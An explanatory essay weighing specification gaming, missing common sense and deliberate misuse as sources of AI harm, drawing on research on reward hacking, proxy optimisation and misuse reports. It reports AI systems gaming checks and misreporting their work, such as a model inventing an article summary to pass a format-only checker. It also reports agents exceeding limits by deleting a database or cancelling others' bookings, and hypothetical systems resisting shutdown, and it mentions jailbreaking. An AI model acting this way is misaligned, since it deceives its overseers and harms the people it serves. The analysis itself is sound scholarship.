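# Specification Gaming, Missing Common Sense and Deliberate Misuse as Sources of Harm from AI

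## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm in several ways. A system may pursue a stated goal in a way that nobody wanted. It may lack, or fail to act on, the background understanding a person would bring to the same job. Or someone may use it to hurt other people on purpose. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which of these matters most, and the answer affects what they should do. A powerful system may misbehave for well-meaning users even if criminals are kept away from it, and a system that follows its user's wishes perfectly can still be used to cause harm.

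Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to pick up a red Lego brick and stack it on a blue one. In one version, the arm learned to flip the red brick over instead. The designers had measured the brick's height from the wrong point. As Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming*, the training score rose with the height of the brick's underside, so the arm could score well by turning the brick upside down on the table without stacking it on the blue one.

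The other case is a criminal operation that OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, described in July 2026. OpenAI reported a network of accounts, very likely in Cambodia, whose operators ran romance, investment and gambling scams. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says they used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to their targets and to produce images of forged passports and legal notices. Some posed as police and demanded made-up fines. OpenAI thinks, from the scammers' own messages, that the operation may have dealt with hundreds of people. Some conversations mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, which the company could not confirm. Another OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), noted that scammers used ChatGPT for messages that might be more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker.

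The robot arm hurt nobody, although it did something its designers did not want. ChatGPT did more or less what its users wanted, which was to help them rob people.

### How a score comes apart from what people want

Reinforcement learning is training in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. At each step the system receives a description of its situation, acts, and gets back a number, the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the system to raise the total reward. The Lego arm's description gave the angles and speeds of its joints, the positions of the two bricks and their distances from the gripper. It didn't include what a stack is or why anyone would want one, so the designers had to express their whole purpose through the reward.

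Rewarding the arm only for a finished stack failed, because random movements almost never produce one and so gave the arm nothing to learn from. Popov and colleagues therefore rewarded progress as well, giving 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for holding it at least three centimetres above the table, and 1 for the stack. Engineers call this reward shaping. Each smaller reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a proxy can go up while the thing it stands for does not. The flip was one of several such failures. In another version the arm did not stack the brick, because the reward for holding it would have stopped before the reward for stacking began. The racing-boat agent that circled for bonus points, the other common example in this literature, also went wrong through shaping. The method can still work, and the team's arm eventually stacked the bricks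 in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

A task specification is everything the designers set up to convey what they want. Krakovna and colleagues use the term broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward, and so also assumptions that nobody thought to state. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three levels of specification. For a robot that has to move a mug, the ideal specification is that the mug reaches its new place soon enough and nothing gets broken. The design specification is what an engineer manages to write down, perhaps a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. The flipped brick came from a gap between the ideal and design specifications, and the training worked as it should.

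*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a formal definition of a hackable reward, taken from work by Skalse and colleagues in 2022. R is the reward the designers wrote down, and T is the reward that would truly capture what they want. R is hackable if optimising it can lower T. For example, an arm that gives up clumsy but sometimes successful stacking for reliable flipping raises its total under R and lowers its total under T. The textbook adds that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree, which makes this an everyday problem for engineers.

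### Names for what goes wrong

Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a task, or scoring well on its measure, in a way its designers did not want. This definition combines two slightly different ones. Krakovna and colleagues define gaming as behaviour that satisfies the letter of the objective but misses the intended outcome, like a student who copies homework. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, instead count an action as gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. In one of their tests, a model has to record confirmed sales and is short of its quota. If it logs a colleague's sale as its own, it has gamed the quota under their definition, but few people would say it followed its instructions to the letter.

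Authors disagree more seriously over "reward hacking". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) and Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treat it as another name for specification gaming. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) treats it as one kind of specification gaming, and reward tampering, in which a system corrupts the process that produces its reward, as a special case of reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that some people use the term only for what happens during training, while others use it for the exploitation of any scoring rule at any time.

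The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives the best reason to care about the terms, because it separates two things that people confuse. In one, a training process rewards behaviour that the developers would rather not have rewarded, and the system learns it. Examples are the Lego flip and a chatbot that learns flattery because human raters liked it. In the other, a model cheats on a task it was given in writing, for example by rewriting the tests its code has to pass. A faulty training reward can cause this kind of cheating, but the post suggests other possible causes, such as persistence that a model learned in sound training and then carried too far. If that is right, catching a model cheating does not show that its training reward was at fault, and fixing training rewards may not stop the cheating.

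It seems clearest to keep "reward hacking" for the exploitation of a reward signal used in training, and to use "specification gaming" for the rest. Much of the current literature uses "reward hacking" more broadly. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), for instance, reports gaming by models that had no training on the task in question. *AI Finds A Way* separates cases where the scoring rule was flawed from cases where the environment left a hole, such as a bug in a simulator, and acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how tests of language models fail, counts four mechanisms under one name and warns against pooling them into a single rate. Two papers that give very different figures for "reward hacking" may therefore be measuring different things.

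Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. The Cambodian scam fits every definition of misuse, but other cases fit only some. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) count a use as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent. Grey and Segerie count any deliberate harmful use, including by states and companies. A government that builds an autonomous weapon and fires it as designed is therefore misusing AI on Grey and Segerie's definition but not on DeepMind's.

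Misalignment occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Shah and colleagues again use a narrower definition, in which the system must know that the developer did not intend the result. They use "know" broadly enough to include a bias that a model has learned as a kind of instinct. If a system causes harm without realising it, they call that a mistake.

Unintended harm is any harm that neither the developer nor the user wanted, whether it comes from specification gaming or from plain error. Gaming is a kind of behavior and unintended harm is a result, and either can occur without the other. The agent that flipped the brick gamed its specification without causing harm. An agent that blacks out a town because nobody told it a power line was faulty causes harm without gaming anything. Whether harms fit neatly into these categories is disputed, and Grey and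 Segerie expect most real cases to mix them.

### Three ways to go wrong without ill will

People often use "lacked common sense" to describe AI failures that have different causes and need different fixes. Common sense here means the unstated background knowledge and priorities a person uses to judge what an instruction permits.

Sometimes the system does not know the relevant background. In the power line example from Shah and colleagues, an agent running a grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. More capable and better-informed systems should make fewer errors like this, and the DeepMind team lists improved capability among the remedies. Ignorance can be hard to spot from behaviour alone, though. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* found that some behaviour that looked safe reflected a misunderstanding of the task rather than good sense.

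Sometimes a system has the relevant background knowledge but does not act on it, because its training favoured something else. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a batch of tasks, each described in its own file, and left one file empty. They told the models that a program would loosely check whether every task had an answer in the right format. In one run Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found the empty file, read the checking program and saw that it checked only format. The model had enough information to report that the file was empty, but it made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

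Their comparison of models suggests that training is a cause. In all four pairs they examined, the version with more reinforcement learning gamed its tasks more often than the version it came from. Differences in skill probably explain some of that gap, since the earlier versions had trouble getting far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what it "knows". The later versions mentioned the loopholes more often, but the researchers could not tell whether those versions considered the loopholes more or only wrote about them more.

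Sometimes the instruction is at fault. For example, a manager might tell a new assistant to delete the old files on a shared drive without saying how old or who still uses them. A careful human might also delete the wrong files or, better, ask which ones to delete. Krakovna and colleagues similarly describe the Lego reward as a specification so broad that a useless solution could satisfy it. A fuller specification would have required the brick's top to be above its bottom and its underside to line up with the top of the blue brick.

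Instructions can also contradict themselves. *The Troy Moment* (2026) uses programming tasks in which the written request and the tests cannot both be met. It studies what makes an AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps) stop, report the problem, reinterpret the rules or carry on until it takes a forbidden shortcut. Background knowledge cannot make such a task doable, so the only sensible response is to report the conflict.

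A rough way to tell these failures apart is to imagine a careful, well-informed person given the same instruction and information. If that person would also have gone wrong, the instruction was bad. If not, the next question is whether the system had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. The test does not always give a single answer. Someone told only to get the underside of the red brick as high as possible might well flip it, so the Lego arm is a case of a bad instruction. It is also a case of missing background, since the arm had no concept of a stack.

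### What "main source of harm" can mean

The question of which is the main source of harm can be read in at least three ways, and people who seem to disagree are often answering different versions of it.

It can mean the most incidents so far. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, keeps a monitor of AI incidents, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on its records up to the end of August 2026. The records label incidents by what they damaged, such as people's rights, physical safety or economic assets. These labels don't show whether anyone intended the damage. A count of incidents also gives each one equal weight, whatever its size.

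It can mean the most damage so far, and the available figures for that are for misuse. In 2025 the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints of fraud in which criminals used AI, with losses of over $893 million, according to Straight Arrow's *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?*. That is roughly $40,000 a complaint, and experts quoted there think the totals are too low because many victims never report. But differences in reporting could explain some of the imbalance. Fraud victims know that they have lost money and have somewhere to complain, while an AI-invented summary in a company's files may go unnoticed and have no obvious place to be reported. Even for misuse, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find little systematic evidence of how common or serious the harms are. Their *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes it as well documented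 that AI-aided scams, blackmail and fake intimate images occur.

It can also mean the most risk from future systems, which can't be settled by counting harms because they have not happened yet. Bengio and colleagues separate these uncertain but possibly severe risks from harms already on record. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that future AI agents with general intelligence would pose a catastrophic risk if misaligned, and that aligned ones would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. Shah and colleagues offer a rough ranking. They expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment would, because ordinary safety engineering already keeps human mistakes from doing harm on that scale, so they leave mistakes out of their plans. By "severe" they mean significant harm to humanity as a whole, so their ranking was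 not meant to measure the harm from the ordinary errors of today's systems.

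## The case that literal pursuit of goals is the main danger

People who rank literal goal pursuit as the main danger are mostly talking about future systems. They ask what would happen if a very capable machine tried as hard as it could to reach a badly stated goal.

The argument is roughly that nobody can write down everything they care about, so any goal people give a machine leaves something out. The harder the machine pursues the goal, the more likely it is to achieve it in a way that sacrifices what they left out. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a powerful enough machine would have reason to acquire them and to resist correction. This could happen without anyone intending harm. Some parts of the argument are supported by proofs or experiments, and others are still conjecture.

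### Genies and paperclips

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected learning machines to cause the kind of trouble that magic causes in folk tales, where it tends to grant wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs, an English couple use a talisman to wish for £200. Machinery then kills their son at the factory where he works, and the company tells them it will pay them £200. Wiener thought that a bottle factory run for maximum output could bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned from war games when to launch a nuclear attack might win on points and destroy its own side.

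Speed mattered to Wiener as much as wording. People usually get what they want by trying something, looking at the result and adjusting, but they can't do that with a machine that acts too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to step in. He said that people using such machines had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In his later book *God and Golem, Inc.*, he wrote that he would hate to ride in the first car with photoelectric steering unless it had a handle he could grab when it headed for a tree. He thought badly stated aims had not already done more damage because people had lacked the technical power to carry them very far.

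In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, imagines a mindless device, the Outcome Pump, that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. The user's mother is inside a burning building and he cannot reach her. He shows the device a photo of her and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he adds a rule against explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The device also has a button the user can press if he regrets the result, and it avoids futures in which he presses it, so a burning beam kills him before he can.

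Yudkowsky argues that more rules would not help, because each rule records a single judgment that the user would have made anyway, and he would need a vast number of rules. The user wants his mother alive, unburnt and not traumatised. He would give up the family dog to save her, though he would rather not. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He supports this with examples but no proof. It is most convincing for a device that can bring about almost any physically possible outcome, and he treats genies that are not very powerful or intelligent as a separate case. In a note of May 2024 he added that the essay is about what a system would have to value, and that he had never claimed a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. It is therefore not enough to reply that a capable system would have the common sense to know what people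 meant.

The best-known version of the argument is the paperclip maximiser, associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), a blog post about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, describes an AI that is ordered to make paperclips. Once the system is powerful enough, it does whatever produces the most of them, such as clearing forests for mines or making paperclips so tiny that they are useless. It also attacks anyone who tries to reprogram it or switch it off, because either would mean fewer paperclips. Much of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) consists of examples of why seemingly easy fixes, such as adding a condition not to kill anyone, would fail.

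Russell's usual example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. He thinks familiar complaints about AI, including those about social media, have the same cause. The system maximises one quantity that is easy to describe, but the people it serves care about many. Russell thinks the mistake is giving a machine a fixed goal at all. He would have it treat orders as evidence about what its owner wants, which it can only ever estimate. If such a machine began turning the owner's dog into paperclips and the owner lunged for the off switch, the machine would treat this as evidence that it was doing the wrong thing and let him switch it off. Russell acknowledges a gap in this proposal. The machine needs a starting list of preferences its owner might have. If the list is too short, it may omit the true preference, and if it is too long, the machine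 can't learn anything general. Russell had no working example of a system that solved this problem.

More recent versions apply the genie fable to AI agents already in use. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), describe an agent that hit a snag in a routine job at a company and deleted the company's database and its backups. Another agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant, since people have never been able to specify their intentions fully. The gym case fits the fable well, but the database case is less clear because the agent may simply have made a mistake.

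*The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute Brookings, goes further and warns that obedient machines may be more dangerous than rebellious ones. As evidence that the harm has begun, it cites a stock market crash set off by trading algorithms, YouTube's promotion of misinformation, and simulations in which military drones might cut their own communication links to complete a mission. It gives each example one sentence, and at least the YouTube case is open to dispute. Slate Star Codex cites studies finding that YouTube's recommendations do not generally radicalise viewers and may do the reverse, although some people say earlier versions of the algorithm were worse.

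### What a stated goal leaves out

The best supported part of the argument is that stated goals are incomplete. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes that, in practice, proxies for complex tasks are nearly always wrong in some respect, and gives the example of a reward function for a self-driving car. A formula that rewards speed and penalises collisions would still leave out comfort, courtesy to cyclists and much else. Economists found the same problem in contracts, which never cover every situation because people make errors, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through and drafting every clause costs money.

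However, the claim is about practice, and no one has proved it for every goal. Earlier work had shown that, in principle, some reward function exists for any behaviour people want, but finding it would require them to know what they wanted in every situation that might come up.

Incomplete goals are also harmless most of the time. Someone who asks a friend for a cup of tea leaves out nearly everything he cares about, but the friend usually makes the tea without harming any of it. The argument therefore needs a reason why a machine pursuing an incomplete goal would damage the things the goal leaves out.

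### How a better score can leave people worse off

Suppose an AI agent at an insurance company has 16 units of effort to divide between handling claims quickly (x) and handling them fairly (y). The company wants both, with diminishing returns on each, so the true value of the agent's work is √x + √y. Because speed is easier to measure than fairness, the company gives the agent a proxy, √x, as its goal.

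At the start, x is 4 and y is 9, which leaves three units idle. The agent can raise its score by putting the idle units into speed and then shifting effort from fairness to speed.

| Speed (x) | Fairness (y) | Proxy, √x | True value, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.46 | 5.46 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.87 | 4.87 |
| 16 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The proxy is a good guide up to x = y = 8, where the company gets the most value that 16 units can produce. But the agent's goal has no term for fairness, so it gives the agent no reason to stop there. Once x passes about 14.6, the company is worse off than before the agent started. Moving the last unit adds 0.13 to the proxy and reduces fairness by 1. A manager who looked only at the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

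Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the machine's goal includes only some of them. If the machine's search settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could score higher by reducing one of the missing attributes and using the freed resources to increase one that the goal includes, so the state would not be final.

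Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result alone does not imply disaster. In the insurance example, fairness drops to zero, yet the total falls only from 5 to 4, because √y cannot go below zero. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to an impossible or undesirable state (diminishing returns and rising costs tend to make this true). Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall a long way. Then, for any bad outcome, the machine is guaranteed to end up somewhere at least as bad if that attribute can fall low enough. This holds for every fixed goal that leaves something out, and for every method of pursuing it.

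They illustrate the theorem with a content recommendation system whose value depends on advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the designers put in the goal, the total value rose at first but eventually fell below its starting level.

How much this proves about real systems depends largely on how much worse the things left out of the goal can get. A power grid or a city's water supply can deteriorate much further than the tone of an email. The proof also assumes that the machine pursues one goal forever and that nobody intervenes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that dropping either assumption changes the result. If the machine can hold everything outside its goal constant, gains on the proxy are real gains. That is hard to do, because it includes many things that nobody has mentioned.

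Alternatively, people can revise the goal as they go. A manager who adds fairness to the agent's goal at x = 8 keeps the 5.66. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revision produces steady improvement if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and has a goal that includes whatever matters most at that moment. If the machine may also waste resources, the safest choice in their model is to switch it off immediately. Even when all three conditions hold, revision works only if the machine does not stop people from changing its goal.

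### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Mathematicians can also ask which proxies would be safe however hard a system pursued them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea of a hackable reward exact by comparing the rankings that two reward functions give to policies. A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect to earn. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

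J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The insurance proxy is hackable because it ranks x = 16, y = 0 above x = y = 8, while the true value ranks them in the opposite order.

Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how easily this happens. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A reward that covers only the attic and bedroom is incomplete but safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worse for the owner. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the reverse. A reward that treats unequal rooms as equal can also be unsafe. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, but the reward counts each as 1. The robot then prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 to the owner, to cleaning only the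 kitchen, worth 3. If the rooms were worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the same reward would be safe.

Their main theorem covers systems that can choose actions at random. When every such policy is available, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. The reason is easiest to see for a system that can flip a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst. A safe proxy and the true reward must agree on which policies those are. Under each reward, any other policy scores the same as some mixture of the two. Suppose a policy scores the same as a mixture with a 60 per cent chance of the best policy under the proxy, but only a 40 per cent chance under the true reward. The proxy then ranks that policy above a 50 per cent mixture, and the true reward ranks it below. Limiting the system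 to policies that score nearly the maximum does not help.

This theorem is the closest the argument comes to a proof of Yudkowsky's line about wishes. A reward for a narrow task is a proxy for the wider set of things people value, so by the theorem the two are always hackable. But Skalse and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from it, writing that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is very strict and counts policies that no training would ever find. The remote possibility that a robot learning to wash dishes could solve climate change while scoring poorly at washing up is enough to make its reward hackable. They also show that if a system has only a finite list of policies to choose from, there is always a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

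*Correlated Proxies* proposes a definition closer to what engineers worry about. The proxy must track the true reward reasonably well under some ordinary behaviour, which serves as the reference. Hacking occurs if a system that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference. Setting the tracking condition aside, an insurance agent that starts at x = 4, y = 9 and ends at x = 16, y = 0 has hacked its goal, because the true value falls from 5 to 4. An agent that starts at x = 1, y = 4 and ends at the same point has not, because the value rises from 3 to 4, even though a better balance was available. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition, which it describes as less strict than the 2022 one, to prove that its method for correcting a proxy prevents hacking in this sense. Some goals are safe enough to be useful under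 the looser definition, whereas nearly every realistic goal is hackable under the stricter one.

### What early systems did with loopholes

Games and simulated robots provided the first evidence that systems would find such gaps. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that played Coast Runners, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to finish the race as fast as possible and, to help it learn, rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks over and over.

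By April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases of specification gaming. In one, researchers used people's judgments to train a simulated hand to grasp an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to grasp it. In another, a simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. In an older case, from 2002, researchers used artificial evolution rather than reinforcement learning to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The resulting circuit instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

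None of this hurt anyone. The collection also consists of cases that somebody found striking enough to report, so it shows that gaming happens and takes many forms, but not how often. Krakovna and colleagues address the objection that real life has no simulator bugs. They point out that the designers had made a false assumption about their simulator, and that designers make false assumptions about the real world too. A system that manages traffic might exploit a security hole in the routing software that its designers never considered. It could also learn to nudge drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach.

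There is better evidence on what happens when optimisation gets stronger. Pan and colleagues (2022), whose work Skalse and colleagues summarise, deliberately built flawed proxies for several simulated environments and trained systems on them. The systems hacked their reward in five of nine settings. In some training runs, the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, and then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. This matches the insurance example, except that the turn was sudden. Good behaviour early in training is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour later. Krakovna and colleagues argue that careful specification matters more as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm can find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss.

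Still, hacking did not appear in four of the nine settings, and Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that engineers had usually been able to avoid it with some care. These results show that the tendency is real, but not that it is universal. The same inventiveness can also be useful. It led DeepMind's program AlphaGo to play Move 37, which surprised expert Go players and proved pivotal in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Tests of current language models give a better idea than the early lists of how often systems game their tasks.

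### Power and resources

A system that is switched off can't make paperclips, win at chess or cure a disease. More money or computing power would help with most aims. Bostrom and others infer from such observations that capable systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power. Turner and colleagues (2021) formalized part of this argument, proving that in most environments of a standard type, and for most reward functions, the best possible policies tend to seek power.

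The proof concerns only the best possible policies, and reinforcement learning often produces worse ones. "Most reward functions" also means most of those that are mathematically possible, whereas developers choose theirs and can discard the ones that turn out badly. Bostrom's further claim, that power-seeking makes even a slightly wrong goal potentially catastrophic, had "yet to be rigorously established" when Skalse and colleagues reviewed it in 2022. It also requires a system with enough ability and access to take power from people who are trying to stop it. This is the most conjectural part of the argument, but the catastrophic versions depend on it, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies work only while people can still correct the machine.

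### Why its holders rank it above misuse

People usually put this danger first because it would remain even if every user meant well. The couple with the monkey's paw wanted some money, the man with the Outcome Pump wanted to save his mother, and whoever ordered the paperclips presumably needed them. Screening customers and arresting fraudsters would not have helped any of these people. On this view, anyone who gives a powerful system an order could cause harm, and there are far more such people than criminals. Wiener's point about weak technology implies that the danger also grows as machines improve, because clumsy tools no longer limit the damage a careless order can do.

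Some writers who warn about the literal pursuit of goals would not rank it as the main danger. Wiener treated the deliberate use of automation for selfish or destructive ends as a separate sin, which he called sorcery, and his examples included nuclear war. Russell gives misuse its own chapter.

This reasoning also doesn't establish that literal pursuit of goals is the main danger. It could cause harm even if there were no bad actors, which makes it a separate danger from misuse but not necessarily a larger one. Misuse would also remain a danger if machines always did what their users meant. To rank literal goal pursuit first, proponents have to show that the harm would be very large, and for that they rely on the claim that a powerful system would resist correction. Someone who doubts that claim can accept the rest of the argument and still expect mostly moderate harms, which people would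 notice and fix by changing the goal.

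## The case that deliberate misuse is the main danger

Someone whose badly stated goal causes damage usually wants to fix the problem, but a fraudster whose chatbot talks a pensioner out of her savings has got what he wanted and will do it again. People who consider misuse the main danger start from this difference. They don't need to predict what goals AI systems might acquire, because many people already have harmful goals and a system that works perfectly will help them pursue those goals. They do need some reason to think that AI gives such people much more power than they had before.

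Malicious users also search for a model's weak points. Suppose a chatbot refuses dangerous requests unless someone phrases them in one odd way that an honest user would hit on once in a million tries. The flaw hardly matters with honest users, but an attacker will look for the phrasing, and once he finds it he can use it every time and share it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in 2025 that no AI company had managed to prevent misuse of its models, despite extensive efforts. Users get around a model's refusals by exploiting conflicts between its training to be helpful and its training to be harmless, and anyone able to retrain the model can remove the refusals cheaply. A model that follows instructions better is more useful to malicious users as well as honest ones.

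Criminals adapt less eagerly than this suggests. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares most cybercrime groups to badly run start-ups. Poorly defended victims are so plentiful that the groups keep sending phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) for as long as phishing works. They change their methods when doing so would raise or restore profits. A defence can therefore last for years if it leaves criminals with easier targets elsewhere, while one that seriously reduces their income gives them a reason to find a way round it.

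An older version of the argument is about people who build harmful systems from scratch. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) calls an AI made malevolent on purpose the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, since its designer can build in any flaw that a careless engineer might introduce by accident. This compares the worst that malicious and careless designers could do but leaves out how many there are of each, and careless engineers are surely more common. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), listed deliberate acts, engineering mistakes and the influence of a system's surroundings as likely routes to dangerous AI, without saying which was most likely. *Unethical Research* (2016) observed that most work on AI safety dealt with unintended problems, such as systems that lack human common sense in interpreting their goals, and reported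 no known publications on how someone might design a malevolent system.

### "AI as normal technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, sets out the best-known recent version of the view that people's purposes matter more than the machine's. They wrote it for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and expect its effects to arrive over decades as organisations learn to use it. The word does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

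If that is right, the risks that deserve most attention come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. The essay's examples include job losses, growing inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and support for authoritarian rule. AI amplifies existing instabilities in society, much as the Industrial Revolution brought exploitation and harsh working conditions along with wealth. Narayanan and Kapoor think these harms are extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

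Much of this is not misuse in the strict sense. A company that replaces its call centre with chatbots knows that people will lose their jobs, but that isn't its aim. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are concerned about the current path of capitalism, and they distinguish this concern from accounts that rely on cyberattackers and similar villains. They also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. Their work therefore supports the claim that human purposes are the main source of danger more strongly than the claim that criminals or terrorists are.

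They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By their definition, a risk is speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further observation or research might show whether it is. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a course that would either hit or miss, so the true chance was 0 or 100 per cent, and the 2 per cent reflected the astronomers' imperfect measurements. Further measurements settled the question. An analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at, say, 10 per cent faces a different kind of uncertainty, which no measurement could settle because the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet.

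Narayanan and Kapoor treat the paperclip maximiser as the same kind of risk as an asteroid, because its assumptions either hold for the AI systems people are building or they don't. They doubt that the assumptions hold, partly because they expect a system that takes instructions too literally to fail earlier, lower-stakes tests.

However, the distinction depends on the kind of uncertainty, not its size. A two per cent chance was a good reason to keep watching the asteroid. If misalignment is speculative in this sense, research might show the risk to be zero or large. The definition also covers part of the risk from misuse. Terrorists could attempt a biological attack without AI, so the risk of one is not zero. How much AI adds to that risk depends partly on whether a chatbot can teach laboratory skills to a novice. Researchers can find this out, and the added risk might turn out to be very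 small, so it is speculative too, at least for now. Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat "speculative" as a reason to ignore a risk, and they make reducing uncertainty one of the main aims of policy.

### Why they put the defences outside the model

AI companies usually defend against misuse by training their models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this can never be the main defence, because whether a request is harmful depends on facts the model doesn't have. Their example is a phishing attack on employees of a large company. The attacker scans social media for personal details, picks out people who have posted too much about themselves, has a model write each of them a persuasive email, and then uses the passwords they give away. Writing a persuasive email is an ordinary marketing task, and the plan that makes it part of a crime is in the attacker's own software,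 where the model has no access to it.

A model with wide access to its users' personal data could judge their intentions better. But that access would break the basic security rule that a program should get only the access it needs, and it would create new ways for the data to leak. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that refusals will either block honest users or fail to stop determined attackers, though they grant that refusals slow down casual offenders. They compare trying to build a model nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer nobody can use for bad things.

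Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences "downstream" of the model, where an attack meets its target. The defences against phishing are email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training. These have improved over decades of attacks by human criminals, and they work whether a person or a machine wrote the email. The defence against biological weapons is to check people who order the materials. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the same defences would give some protection against a misaligned AI.

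The argument fits phishing unusually well because each step of a phishing attack looks innocent. A request for complete instructions for making a nerve agent is much less ambiguous, and refusing it inconveniences few honest people. The argument therefore makes a good case for filters and screening everywhere, but a weaker one against refusing to give information that has few harmless uses.

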